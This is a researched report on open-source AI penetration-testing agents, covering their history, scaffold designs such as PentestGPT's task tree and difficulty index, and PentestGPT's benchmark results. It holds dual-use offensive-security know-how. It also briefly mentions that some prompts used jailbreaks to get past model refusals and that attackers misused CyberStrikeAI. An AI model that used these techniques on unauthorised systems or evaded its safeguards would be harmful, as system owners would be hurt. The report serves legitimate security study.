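# Open-source AI penetration testing tools: what they reported, who used them and what they showed about offensive capability

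## What are these tools, and who builds them?

Open-source AI penetration testing tools are free programs that use large language models to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. The best known, PentestGPT, appeared in 2023, and academics, security practitioners and small companies have since released many others. The developers also report which practice machines their tools broke into, with which language model, and sometimes at what cost. Much of the other evidence about AI's hacking ability comes from the companies that build the models or from government testers, so these reports may offer another way to estimate how fast that ability is rising. Their reliability depends partly on who ran the tests and what commercial interest they had in the results.

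A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the standard procedure into five phases. In reconnaissance, the tester learns what the organisation has exposed to the network. Scanning then shows which programs answer on each machine, and in which versions. In vulnerability assessment, the tester identifies the flaws worth attacking, and in exploitation uses one of them to get in. Post-exploitation covers everything after entry, including a written report that the owner can use to fix the flaws. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separately lists two steps that often follow entry: privilege escalation, in which the tester turns an ordinary user's access into an administrator's, and lateral movement, in which the tester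 moves from one machine to the next.

Professional penetration testers work in companies' own security teams or for consultancies. Others hunt for "bug bounties", the rewards that some companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The work is slow and the skills are scarce, so most systems go untested most of the time. Keygraph's *Shannon*, the project page of one of the newer tools, bases its sales pitch on this gap, saying that software teams change their code constantly but commission a penetration test once a year.

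Testers have long had programs for the separate steps. Nmap scans networks, sqlmap attacks databases through web pages, and Metasploit holds a library of ready-made attacks. The judgement between steps was harder to automate, because it involves reading one program's output, working out what it means and choosing what to try next. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a fully automated system remained out of reach because it would need both a deep understanding of vulnerabilities and a plan of attack. Language models looked promising for this work because they learn much published security knowledge from their training text, can write code, and can interpret output that no programmer foresaw.

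The owner of a small online shop who worries that a stranger could read her customers' orders might describe the site to a chatbot, run the command it suggests, paste in the result and ask for the next step. The language model behind the chatbot is the *underlying model*. She could then write a short program that passes commands and results back and forth, keeps notes on what has already failed, and gives the model access to Nmap and a web browser. Everything in that program is *scaffold*. Once the model and scaffold choose and run commands in a loop, without her carrying out each step, the two together are an *agent*. To tell a real break-in from a mistaken report of one, she could hide a random string of characters among the orders. If the agent returns the string, it got in. Security people call such a string a *flag*, and a hacking exercise in which players prove success by retrieving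 flags is *capture the flag*, or CTF.

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the target is a mobile industrial robot. Asked to find robots on the local network, the agent scanned it with Nmap and found one machine with a web interface. It logged in with the factory username and password, both "admin", which was enough to operate the robot. A further scan found the software version, which the agent matched to two published vulnerabilities. These steps would be easy for a professional, but the novelty was that the agent carried them out without anyone typing the commands.

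### The projects, 2023 to 2026

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some of whom worked on PentestGPT, say it began in 2022 and was disclosed in 2023. An early copy of the project page, *PentestGPT*, lists a major update on 30 May 2023. PentestGPT was originally an assistant that proposed commands for a person to run. Version 1.0, which DEV.co's *PentestGPT* dates to 24 December 2025, turned it into an agent. In 2026, Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* described an edition that operates Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and keeps the older interactive design as a legacy option. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it.

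hackingBuddyGPT has nearly as long a history. Its author began trying out language models on Linux and Windows networks in 2023, according to netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security*, the page of an Austrian grant programme, and made the subject a doctoral project at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. The project, also under the MIT licence, aims to let security researchers put a language model to work in fifty lines of code or fewer.

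Several more tools appeared in 2025. PentAGI, from a group called VXControl, dates from early that year, according to Emelia's *PentAGI Review*, and is also under the MIT licence. In April the Spanish company Alias Robotics presented CAI (Cybersecurity AI). A developer known as westonbrown released the first version of Cyber-AutoAgent on 8 June, according to the release list in *Release v0.1.3*. The makers of Strix opened its GitHub repository on 5 August, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Strix uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT.

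The security researcher Muhammad Osama built HexStrike AI, which the specialist press had covered by September 2025 (Darknet, 2025). It connects existing AI assistants, such as Claude and Copilot, to more than 150 security programs that the assistants can run for the user. Berkowitz noted in *HexStrike AI* that Osama had declared the MIT licence but had not yet supplied a licence file.

By the spring of 2026 the company Keygraph had published Shannon, which reads a web application's source code and then attacks the running application. Its licence, the AGPL, requires anyone who offers a modified version, even as an online service, to share the changes with its users.

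CyberStrikeAI became widely known through its misuse. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the tool in late September 2026 and withdrew it about two months later, after attackers had used it. The article is also one of the few public sources that mention Cairn, which it lists among the tools behind automated attacks that the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned about in November. It gives neither an author nor a release date for Cairn, so the project can be dated only by its misuse.

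Academic research on penetration testing with language models also grew. A survey by He and colleagues collected 81 papers on the subject and closely related work, including 2 from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Gelei Deng, lead author of the PentestGPT paper, also co-wrote the survey.

### Who the builders are

Two of the projects began in universities. Deng and Yi Liu, joint first authors of the PentestGPT paper, were at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and most of their co-authors held academic posts there, in Australia or in Austria. They still call PentestGPT a research prototype, and on the project's page they warn users about third parties who sell paid products under its name. The project also has industry ties. Deng and colleagues name AWS, Huawei and TikTok as partners, and one of the ten authors, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, belonged to Alias Robotics.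 hackingBuddyGPT's author worked as a penetration tester before the doctorate. Besides the netidee grant, hackingBuddyGPT won a place in the 2024 accelerator run by GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, which provides money and mentoring, according to TU Wien Informatics' *HackingBuddyGPT Snatches a Seat in This Year's GitHub Accelerator Program* (2024).

Cyber-AutoAgent is the closest of these tools to a grassroots project. westonbrown, in *Cyber-AutoAgent*, calls it "an experimental side project" and credits outside contributors. westonbrown archived it on 29 November 2025, less than six months after the first release, explaining that the work now needed someone's full attention and that other commitments left no time for it. Another developer then continued the project. double16 (2026), in *Cyber AutoAgent*, describes the continuation as meant for small and mid-sized models that people can run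 on their own machines, because not everyone can pay for the large commercial ones and because clients' data is sensitive. This makes it harder to track capability over time through volunteer projects, since one may stop before the next generation of models arrives, and whoever continues it may care more about practical use than about testing the strongest model available.

HexStrike AI is also the work of one person, though its developer, Osama, is a security professional with a senior post at the company Lyrie.ai. PentAGI's developer, VXControl, is harder to classify. Emelia describes it as a GitHub organisation focused on security tools, and says PentAGI is entirely free apart from what the user pays for model access. VXControl says the tool is for security professionals, researchers and enthusiasts.

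Other developers offer a free tool alongside a paid version. Keygraph offers Shannon Lite, which is open, and Shannon Pro, which is commercial. Lite prompts a model to review source code. Pro adds a full analysis of how data moves through the program and tests for errors in business logic, such as letting one customer open another's documents. Strix's project page advertises a hosted platform and an enterprise edition with dedicated support. Alias Robotics, which receives co-funding from the European Innovation Council, gives CAI away for research but requires a licence for professional use. Many open-source advocates would not call that open source, since the usual definition allows any use, including commercial use. According to Alias Robotics' *CAI*, the paid edition has "Cutting-edge features 6+ months ahead of open source".

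That half-year delay matters when these tools are used as evidence. If a company reserves its best work for subscribers, an outsider who tests the free edition measures something older and weaker than what the company has. The company's own published scores may overstate what its tools can do, because they also serve as advertising. Readers therefore need to know which edition produced a score and who reported it, though neither problem makes the scores false.

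"Grassroots" is thus a poor description of several of the best-known projects, and it is easy to move between research and commerce. PentestGPT and CAI are the clearest example. Mayoral-Vilches, Martin Pinzger and Stefan Rass are authors of both papers, and in June 2025 the PentestGPT page carried a notice that the tool's authors had launched CAI as the next step, which directed users of a free academic tool to a company's product. The notice overstated the overlap, since seven of PentestGPT's ten authors, including Deng, are not on the CAI paper.

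In the CAI paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also rank open-source tools on four levels of autonomy. They put PentestGPT on the second level, where a model plans and a person does the rest, two other research systems on the third, and only CAI on the fourth. The third-level systems already plan, scan and exploit, so the only ability that separates the top two levels is applying countermeasures after an attack. Under different criteria, CAI would have shared the top level with other systems.

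Alias Robotics is the most explicit in presenting itself as an independent source of evidence about AI's hacking ability. Its documentation describes open development as "a transparent benchmark of what AI systems can actually do", and the CAI paper argues that AI companies understate their models' hacking skills. The claim to transparency has some merit, because outsiders can repeat a test when the code is open, whereas few can repeat a laboratory's internal evaluation. But although Alias Robotics is independent of the large laboratories, it sells AI security tools and so benefits when people believe that AI hacks well.

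Even that independence is limited, because most of these projects build only the scaffold and rely on a laboratory's model. They can be tested only with the models that laboratory has chosen to release. Keygraph built Shannon on Anthropic's software kit for agents and tests it mainly with Claude models; support for other providers is experimental. Cyber-AutoAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default. PentAGI, by contrast, supports more than ten providers as well as models on the user's own hardware, and Alias Robotics hosts its own security models.

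## How does a language model carry out a penetration test?

A language model can only read and write text, so it needs a person or a program to run its commands on a real system and return the results. A person did this in the first version of PentestGPT, and software does it in most of the tools that followed. In both cases, the model has to keep track of what it has found over dozens of steps and make good choices about what to try next. Much of the scaffold in these tools helps with this.

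### The three modules of 2023

Before building PentestGPT, Deng and colleagues had three chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, guide attacks on practice machines. The chatbots handled many individual steps well but had recurring weaknesses. They lost track of earlier findings because long tests exceeded the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. They also focused on whatever had come up last, pursuing one service and neglecting the others. Finally, they made up commands, sometimes using the wrong settings for the right program and sometimes naming programs that did not exist.

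PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each of which has a separate conversation with the model. Deng and colleagues took the idea from human teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the overall plan and other testers carry out single tasks without knowing the full plan.

The reasoning module acts as the lead tester. It maintains the Pentesting Task Tree, a running record of what the test has covered and what remains. Formally, the tree is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of nodes and A gives each node a set of attributes, each with a name and a value, such as a status of "completed". One root node has no parent, and every other node has exactly one. In practice, the tree is a nested list in ordinary English. An entry for the web service might contain one entry for finding hidden pages and another for testing the input fields, each marked as done, failed or still to do. The tree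 was meant to prevent the loss of context by condensing a long test into a short list. It also works against fixation, because the model's input includes the open tasks on every branch when it chooses the next one.

When a result comes in, the reasoning module updates the tree. PentestGPT then checks that only *leaf nodes*, the entries with nothing beneath them, have changed. It does this because a single command should affect only the lowest-level task it belongs to, so a change higher up suggests that the model has made something up. If PentestGPT finds such a change, it sends the tree back for correction. Once the tree passes the check, the module lists the tasks that are ready to start, estimates which is most likely to lead to a break-in, and passes that one on.

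The check is better at catching errors in the tree's structure than errors in its contents. If the model recorded a failed login as a successful one, the error would be in a leaf and the check would miss it. Deng and colleagues conceded that mistakes could still get through, and gave this as a reason to keep a person involved.

The generation module turns the chosen task into instructions a person can carry out. It starts a new session for each task so that information from the rest of the test does not interfere. It first expands the task into detailed steps, taking into account the available programs, then writes the exact commands or describes what to click. Deng and colleagues separated these two stages to reduce invented commands.

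The parsing module condenses the lengthy output of security programs. One scan of a website can produce thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's input. The module also condenses web pages, source code and the user's own instructions. It uses a different set of prompts for each kind of text, and the user has to label which kind it is.

The person runs every command and pastes in the result. PentestGPT also lets the user question the plan in a side conversation, which uses a copy of the tree and leaves the original unchanged unless the user explicitly asks to change it. The preliminary study with the three chatbots had stricter rules. Testers had to carry out the chatbots' instructions even when they could see a mistake, so the chatbots made the plans. The testers could, however, adjust commands written for older versions of a program, and they used their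 own expertise to operate programs with graphical interfaces.

Deng and colleagues illustrate one cycle with Carrier, a medium-difficulty machine on Hack The Box, a platform of deliberately vulnerable machines for practice. The tree starts with one completed scan, which found three open ports, the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections. The only leaf ready to start is the task of identifying the program that answers on each port. The reasoning module selects this task, and the generation module writes a command for the scanner Nmap. The person runs the command. The output identifies a web server and a remote-login service, with their versions, and shows that a filter is blocking the third port, which is used for file transfer.

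The reasoning module adds these findings to the tree, and PentestGPT compares the new version with the old one to confirm that only leaves have changed. The model can now either scan the website or look up known flaws in the remote-login program. The tree holds no estimate of how hard either task will be, so the model follows a rule of thumb that web services are usually more vulnerable and picks the website. The generation module then proposes Nikto, a program that scans web servers, and the next cycle begins.

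The designers considered simpler ways to keep the model from losing context. The largest GPT-4 window at the time held 32,000 tokens, which they judged too small for a whole test, and even within that limit the model gave more weight to recent text. They also tried a vector database, which retrieves the stored passages closest in meaning to a question, but many scan results are nearly identical and the database tended to return the wrong ones.

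The finished tool was small, with 1,900 lines of code and 740 lines of prompts. Some prompts used jailbreaks, wording that gets around a model's refusal to discuss hacking.

### The Supervisor, the Executor and the controller

PentestGPT has had several autonomous designs since then. Version 1.0 used Claude Code or Codex to type the commands and worked through fixed stages. For a CTF exercise, these were reconnaissance, exploitation and a written walkthrough. For a penetration test, they were finding the exposed systems, identifying vulnerabilities and writing a report. Deng and colleagues still describe these stages on the project's public page. But according to PentestGPT's *Claude guide*, a file of instructions for the AI assistant that works on the code, the developers have removed that version, along with another agent that divided the work among an instructor, an executor and a judge.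 The newer agent they now maintain has a different structure.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed outside account of the newer agent. The agent uses a language model in two roles, the Supervisor and the Executor, and has a controller made of ordinary code with no model in it.

The Supervisor plans the test. It reads a summary of the work so far, then either selects one task or proposes that the test is complete. It can add only one new task at a time and must select that task immediately, which prevents it from building up a list of speculative tasks. Each task has a target, an objective, a completion condition and a list of the tasks it depends on. The six task types are discover, enumerate (list what a service exposes), test, exploit, verify and recover.

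The controller checks the Supervisor's decision and gives the task to the Executor, which runs the programs it needs and returns a result in a fixed format. The controller checks that result and writes it to a database. Both model roles start a new conversation each time, so the database is the agent's only lasting memory. The model can only submit entries, which code accepts or rejects, whereas in the 2023 design it wrote its own record of the test.

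The main condition for acceptance is that an observation must be an exact, unbroken passage from the output of a command or tool that really ran. If the Executor reports a password, for example, the text it cites must appear in that output. According to PentestGPT's documentation, an unsupported paraphrase may count as progress on a task but never as evidence. A command that ran and failed can support a negative finding, but a fault in the connection to the tool cannot. When output is too long to store, the agent keeps at most the last 4,000 characters, which also count only as progress.

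This guards against invented findings much more strictly than the leaf check, but it cannot establish that the model has interpreted the passage correctly. For example, the model could accurately quote the word "admin" from a page to support a false claim of administrator access. The maintainers acknowledge this problem. For CTF exercises, they compare the agent's answer with the real flag, which they hide from the agent during the test, but they say other goals need their own verifiers.

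The controller also does little to restrict what the models do during a task. Both roles have full access to the files and programs in their environment, and the agent logs their actions but doesn't block them. The developers instead rely on the user to run the agent on an isolated, disposable machine that can reach only authorised targets.

The database keeps the whole history, but Lovelace and colleagues report that the Supervisor receives only the open tasks, the four most recently closed tasks, six recent observations, any older observations that current work depends on, and short summaries and error reports. The Executor receives even less: its task, the evidence the task is based on, up to two observations from earlier attempts and one error report.

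Short views keep old material from crowding the context window, but when an early finding drops out of the Supervisor's view, the Supervisor may order the same exploration again. The maintainers call this *controller convergence* and describe it as the agent's main demonstrated performance problem.

Lovelace and colleagues found signs of a different problem, in which the Supervisor seemed to have trouble moving from investigation to attack. A better memory would not fix this. They ran the agent three times against Enigma, a longer Hack The Box machine on which the maintainers' attempt had failed. Each run used 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all to list and test services, and none gained a foothold. The Supervisor never repeated a task with the same objective, but it kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions. In two of the runs, the final record contained no exploitation attempts.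 Three runs on one machine are too few to establish the cause.

### A number for difficulty

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, had also put much of the blame on planning, after studying failed runs of five older tools. Agents could not estimate how many more steps a path needed, so some persisted with hopeless attacks and others kept gathering information without using it. The paper presents PentestGPT v2, which tries to estimate difficulty as it works. PentestGPT v2 differs from the maintained agent that shares its name. For instance, only v2 consults a library of security documentation during a test.

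For each path it might follow, v2 calculates a Task Difficulty Index (TDI):

TDI = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

Every term runs from 0 to 1, and a higher total means a harder path.

H is the horizon, the model's estimate of how many steps remain. PentestGPT v2 rescales the estimates so that the shortest open path scores 0 and the longest scores 1. This keeps the ranking of the paths but discards the step counts, which are unreliable. In a pilot study of 50 recorded runs, the model's raw estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked paths fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

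E is the confidence in the evidence, averaged over the findings along the path. A working password scores 1.0 and a confirmed flaw with an available exploit 0.8. A software version that matches a known flaw scores 0.5, and a service that merely exists scores 0.3.

C is the share of the context window already in use. Deng and colleagues included it because models follow instructions less reliably as the window fills. In their tests, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

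S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the path, adjusted by Laplace smoothing so that one early failure doesn't reduce it to zero. The usual formula is (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), so an untried path starts at 0.5.

When the index is above 0.6, the agent explores, looking for more information before committing. Below 0.3, it attacks. Between those values, the model receives the four terms and chooses whether to explore or attack. If the index is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent abandons the path.

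Suppose that an agent can approach a machine through its website or its remote-login service. On the website it has found a web server (0.3), matched the server's version to known flaws (0.5) and found a login form (0.3), so the average evidence score, E, is 0.37. Suppose also that the website is the longer path, the context window is a tenth full and the agent has not attempted anything yet. The index is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.61, and the agent explores. The table follows the test from there. The evidence scores for the website come from an example in the paper, and the other values are illustrative.

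| Situation | H | E | C | S | TDI | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website: login form found, no flaw confirmed | 1 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | Explore |
| Website: flaw confirmed in the form (0.8), two successes in two attempts | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Attack |
| Remote login: service identified, four failed attempts | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.82 | Abandon |

The result in the last row depends heavily on how full the context window is. No finding scores below 0.3 for evidence, so the other three terms add up to at most 0.71, even for the longest path with no success. Under the published weights, the agent therefore cannot abandon any path until the window is more than 45% full. But v2 starts to compress its notes as the window approaches 40%, which lowers C and makes the threshold harder to reach. The paper does not discuss this interaction.

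Deng and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations on 30 recorded runs. Results stayed within about 3% across those combinations, so the exact weights seem to matter little.

The index also affects which path the agent considers next. PentestGPT v2 keeps its attack tree in code outside the conversation, where the model cannot corrupt it, and gives each node a score:

Score = P + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n) − 0.5 × TDI

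P is the path's promise, an estimate between 0 and 1 of its chance of success. N is the number of actions in the whole test, and n is the number spent on that branch. The middle term is larger for branches the agent has neglected, which encourages it to switch from its current task. The last term penalises difficulty. After each action, v2 calculates a new promise by adding 70% of the old one to 30% of a mark for the outcome, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. A promise of 0.5 therefore rises to 0.65 after a success and falls to 0.38 after a failure.

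The method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games. Those programs can play out a position many times to see how it ends, whereas v2 has to rely on its difficulty estimate. When the agent breaks into a machine, new branches start from there. If it finds a password, it also reconsiders abandoned branches where the password might help.

To guard against commands the model invents, v2 has a separate layer of code covering 38 security programs. It gives the model a description of the input each program expects and catches malformed input before anything runs.

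The index does not distinguish unfamiliar problems from hopeless ones. On the practice machine PlayerTwo, for example, the way in was through a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the right service but abandoned it after three failed attempts.

### Many agents or one

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing these systems by three functions: planner, executor and perceptor. In the 2023 PentestGPT, the reasoning module is roughly the planner and the parsing module the perceptor, while the generation module and the person using the tool share the executor's work. Other developers divide these functions among more agents or give them all to one.

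PentAGI, built by VXControl, divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator receives the goal and coordinates three specialists. A researcher gathers information and consults sources on known vulnerabilities, a developer plans the attack, and an executor runs the commands inside isolated software environments (containers). The standard container for security work comes with more than 20 programs, including Nmap, Metasploit and sqlmap. The agents draw on long-term memory, the context of the current work and a history of earlier episodes.

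Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead designed CAI as a set of building blocks from which users assemble specialised agents and connect them to security programs. They place CAI at the top of their own scale of autonomy but still have a person supervise it. Unlike both tools, Shannon starts from the application's source code.

Specialisation gives each agent shorter instructions and a narrower conversation, but it also creates more handovers, and a detail that one agent leaves out of its report may never reach the next. In the v2 paper, Deng and colleagues argue that separate roles mainly compensated for older models' trouble with long instructions. They built v2 as a single agent and implemented its planning and memory in code.

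The simplest scaffold is a short prompt and access to a shell, the text window in which a user types commands. The model reads the goal, writes a command, reads the output and writes another, until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the oldest text drops out. This scaffold has no task tree or difficulty index, so the model has to plan within the conversation.

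To find out what their staged version 1.0 was adding, PentestGPT's developers merged its instructions into one prompt and made a single call to Claude Code or Codex for each target. Across ten targets and four models, the single call solved 22 of 40 cases and the staged version solved 21. Claude Code and Codex are agents with their own command loops, so the single call still relied on scaffolding built by an AI laboratory.

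### Security programs for general assistants

If a general coding assistant already has the loop, a security developer can supply just the programs. The assistant usually connects to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for linking AI assistants to outside tools and data. The developer writes an *MCP server*, a program that lists the available functions, describes each one and specifies its inputs. The assistant passes this list to its model. When the model chooses a function and fills in the inputs, the server runs the corresponding program and returns the output as text. The model then decides what to do next, as it would after running code.

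In the shop example from the previous section, the owner could connect her assistant to a server that offers Nmap and a web scanner, then ask the assistant to test her site. She would no longer need to write a program to pass commands back and forth. The same server would work with any assistant that supports the standard.

Version 0.14.0 of the free tool pentest-ai, released in May 2026, makes more than 200 security programs available to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and any other assistant that supports MCP. The assistant can request the list of programs, plan which to use, install any that are missing and run them, without needing a separate command for each one. According to the installation guide, the server needs no paid model account of its own because the user's assistant supplies the model. HexStrike AI also provides the tools and leaves the model to the user's assistant.

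With this arrangement, the company that makes the assistant provides most of the planning and memory described above. A better assistant improves the penetration test without any change to the security tool, but the company's restrictions on hacking also apply. When Lovelace and colleagues ran the maintained PentestGPT agent on Claude, Anthropic's safeguards interrupted some early trials until the company approved the researchers under its Cyber Verification Program. They had no such interruptions with the 2023 design, which they ran on university computers with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download.

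## What did PentestGPT's first tests show?

Deng and colleagues posted their first results for PentestGPT in August 2023 and presented a revised version at USENIX Security a year later. The main result was a 228.6% gain in completed tasks. That figure combines the effects of a better model and the scaffold, and it depends on allowing five attempts at each machine. The models they used are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what such tools can do now.

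### Thirteen machines, 182 sub-tasks

The benchmark has 13 vulnerable machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, a similar platform. Seven are easy, four medium and two hard. They cover every category in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web application security risks.

Earlier benchmarks tended to record only whether the tester got in. To measure partial progress, Deng and colleagues split the standard solution to each machine, its *walkthrough*, into sub-tasks such as scanning for open ports or cracking a password. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs, and the researchers adjusted the list of sub-tasks where a machine had more than one solution. The final list had 182 sub-tasks.

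Each sub-task has the same weight, so a port scan counts as much as a working exploit, and a model can complete a fair number of sub-tasks without coming close to a break-in. The benchmark has no harmless targets, so it cannot measure how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. The difficulty ratings were not fully independent, because the certified testers who confirmed them included some of the paper's authors, according to the 2023 version.

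The researchers first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard as plain chatbots. Certified testers carried out each chatbot's proposals and reported the results, under the strict rules described in the previous section. The researchers told the chatbots not to use all-in-one vulnerability scanners such as OpenVAS, but allowed specialised programs such as sqlmap. Each chatbot had five attempts at each machine, 195 in all. A machine or sub-task counted as completed if any of the five attempts completed it, a rule known as *best-of-five*.

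The researchers then tested PentestGPT in the same environment, running it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left out Bard because they had no programmatic access to it. The paper does not report whether the testers ever corrected the task tree themselves.

| Model or tool | Easy machines solved (of 7) | Medium (of 4) | Hard (of 2) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
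| Bard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 87 or 95 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 138 |

Plain GPT-4 completed 71% of the sub-tasks on easy machines, 42% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones, by the higher of two totals given in the paper. No system tested solved a hard machine. Deng and colleagues explain that hard machines often contain "rabbit holes", services that look vulnerable but lead nowhere, and that the real way in tends to be unusual. On the hard machine Falafel, for example, it is a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the database through a web page. sqlmap is built for this kind of attack but fails there, so the tester has to write the attack by hand.

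The chatbots did best at routine work. Each of the three completed nine of the 12 port scans, and GPT-4 also completed eight of the 11 sub-tasks that involved writing code to open a shell on the target. GPT-4 completed only five of the 18 code analysis sub-tasks, and the other two chatbots completed four each, although Deng and colleagues also list code analysis among the models' strengths.

### Why attempts failed

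The researchers recorded why each chatbot's attempts failed. Some attempts failed for more than one reason, so the reasons total 285, well above the number of attempts.

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of earlier findings | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrong or invented command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan results | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
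| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not write a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

Lost context, the problem the task tree was meant to solve, was the most common cause of failure for all three chatbots. GPT-4 has the highest count only in the last row, possibly because it got far enough to need an exploit more often than the others did.

The chatbots also suggested unnecessary steps that were not in the walkthroughs. The most common was brute force, which means guessing a password by trying very many of them. The chatbots suggested it 235 times, more than the next three kinds of unnecessary step combined, and GPT-4 did so most often. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from reports of real break-ins, where password guessing is common.

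PentestGPT corrected some of these faults. The VulnHub machine Hackable II has a file-transfer service that accepts uploads from anyone and a website that displays the same files. To break in, the tester has to upload a malicious file through the file-transfer service and open it through the website. Plain GPT-4 found the upload flaw but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT examined both services before concentrating on either, found that the files were the same, and directed the tester to upload a malicious file.

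PentestGPT still relied too much on brute force, and always tried to guess the password of the remote-login service before looking for vulnerabilities. It could not interpret images, and it struggled to write detailed exploit code within a few tries. It could collect people's names from a website but did not turn them into a list of likely passwords, as a human tester might. The researchers did not expect the scaffold to help much on hard machines, because it adds nothing to what the model knows about vulnerabilities.

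### The 228.6% gain

The headline increase of 228.6% compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4, which completed 138 sub-tasks, with plain GPT-3.5, which completed 42, so both the model and the scaffold changed. The conference abstract by Deng and colleagues names GPT-3.5 as the baseline but doesn't mention that PentestGPT was using GPT-4. The paper's introduction also gives the gain over plain GPT-4.

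The published counts make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Comparison | Sub-tasks | Increase | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3.5 to PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 42 to 138 | 228.6% | Model and scaffold |
| Plain GPT-3.5 to PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 42 to 50 | 19.0% | Scaffold |
| Plain GPT-4 to PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 87 to 138 | 58.6% | Scaffold |
| The same, with the higher count for GPT-4 | 95 to 138 | 45.3% | Scaffold |
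| Plain GPT-3.5 to plain GPT-4 | 42 to 87 | 107.1% | Model |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 to PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 50 to 138 | 176.0% | Model |

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 increased the number of completed sub-tasks by a larger percentage than adding the scaffold did, regardless of which change was made first. The scaffold helped GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5, adding 51 sub-tasks to its total compared with eight. A weak model may manage the task tree too badly to benefit from it. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor result with GPT-3.5 to its lack of knowledge about penetration testing.

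With PentestGPT, GPT-4 completed 51 more sub-tasks than it did alone, 30 of them on medium machines, 17 on easy ones and four on hard ones. The number of machines it fully completed rose from five of 13 to eight, and GPT-3.5's total rose from one to two.

The discrepancy in GPT-4's count arose when the paper was revised. In the 2023 version, every set of results for plain GPT-4 adds up to 87 sub-tasks. In the 2024 version, the table comparing the three chatbots has 95, with three more on easy machines, three more on medium ones and two more on hard ones. The chart comparing GPT-4 with PentestGPT still uses the old numbers, and the 58.6% gain is based on them. The paper does not explain the change. If the higher count is correct and PentestGPT's count is unaffected, the gain from the scaffold falls to 45%, but whatever raised GPT-4's count might have raised PentestGPT's too.

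The 2024 paper is also inconsistent about plain GPT-4's context window, which it gives as 32,000 tokens when describing the experiment but 8,000 when explaining why the chatbots lost track of earlier findings. PentestGPT ran with the larger window. If plain GPT-4 had the smaller one, some of PentestGPT's advantage came from the larger window rather than the scaffold.

Under the best-of-five rule, a sub-task needed to succeed only once in five attempts, so PentestGPT's total of 138 may combine progress from different attempts. Perhaps no single attempt at a machine got as far as the total for that machine suggests.

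The PentestGPT website gives yet another set of figures, with GPT-3.5 completing 35% of tasks, GPT-4 47% and PentestGPT 80%. Its results table labels PentestGPT's result an improvement of 228.6%. In the paper, GPT-3.5 completed 23% of sub-tasks and PentestGPT 76%. The label doesn't match the website's percentages, because 80 is 228.6% of 35, which is an increase of 128.6%.

Deng and colleagues tested which parts of the scaffold mattered by switching off one module at a time, using GPT-4 throughout.

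| Version of PentestGPT | Machines solved (of 13) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| All three modules | 8 | 138 |
| No parsing module | 6 | 115 |
| No generation module | 5 | 100 |
| No reasoning module | 4 | 74 |

The reasoning module, which keeps the task tree, was clearly the most important. Without it, the tool did worse than plain GPT-4. Deng and colleagues think this happened because the generation module kept adding detailed instructions to the conversation, which made it harder for the model to find the information it needed. They call the loss from removing the parsing module slight, though it caused the tool to fail on two of the eight machines.

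### Ten active machines

Deng and colleagues also ran PentestGPT with GPT-4 on ten active Hack The Box machines, meaning ones the platform had not yet retired. Five were easy and five were medium. PentestGPT again had five attempts at each machine. Success meant capturing the root flag, which requires full administrator access.

PentestGPT solved five of the ten machines at least once, four of them easy and one medium, but only 17 of its 50 attempts succeeded. The gap in success between easy and medium machines is much larger when measured by attempts than by machines solved.

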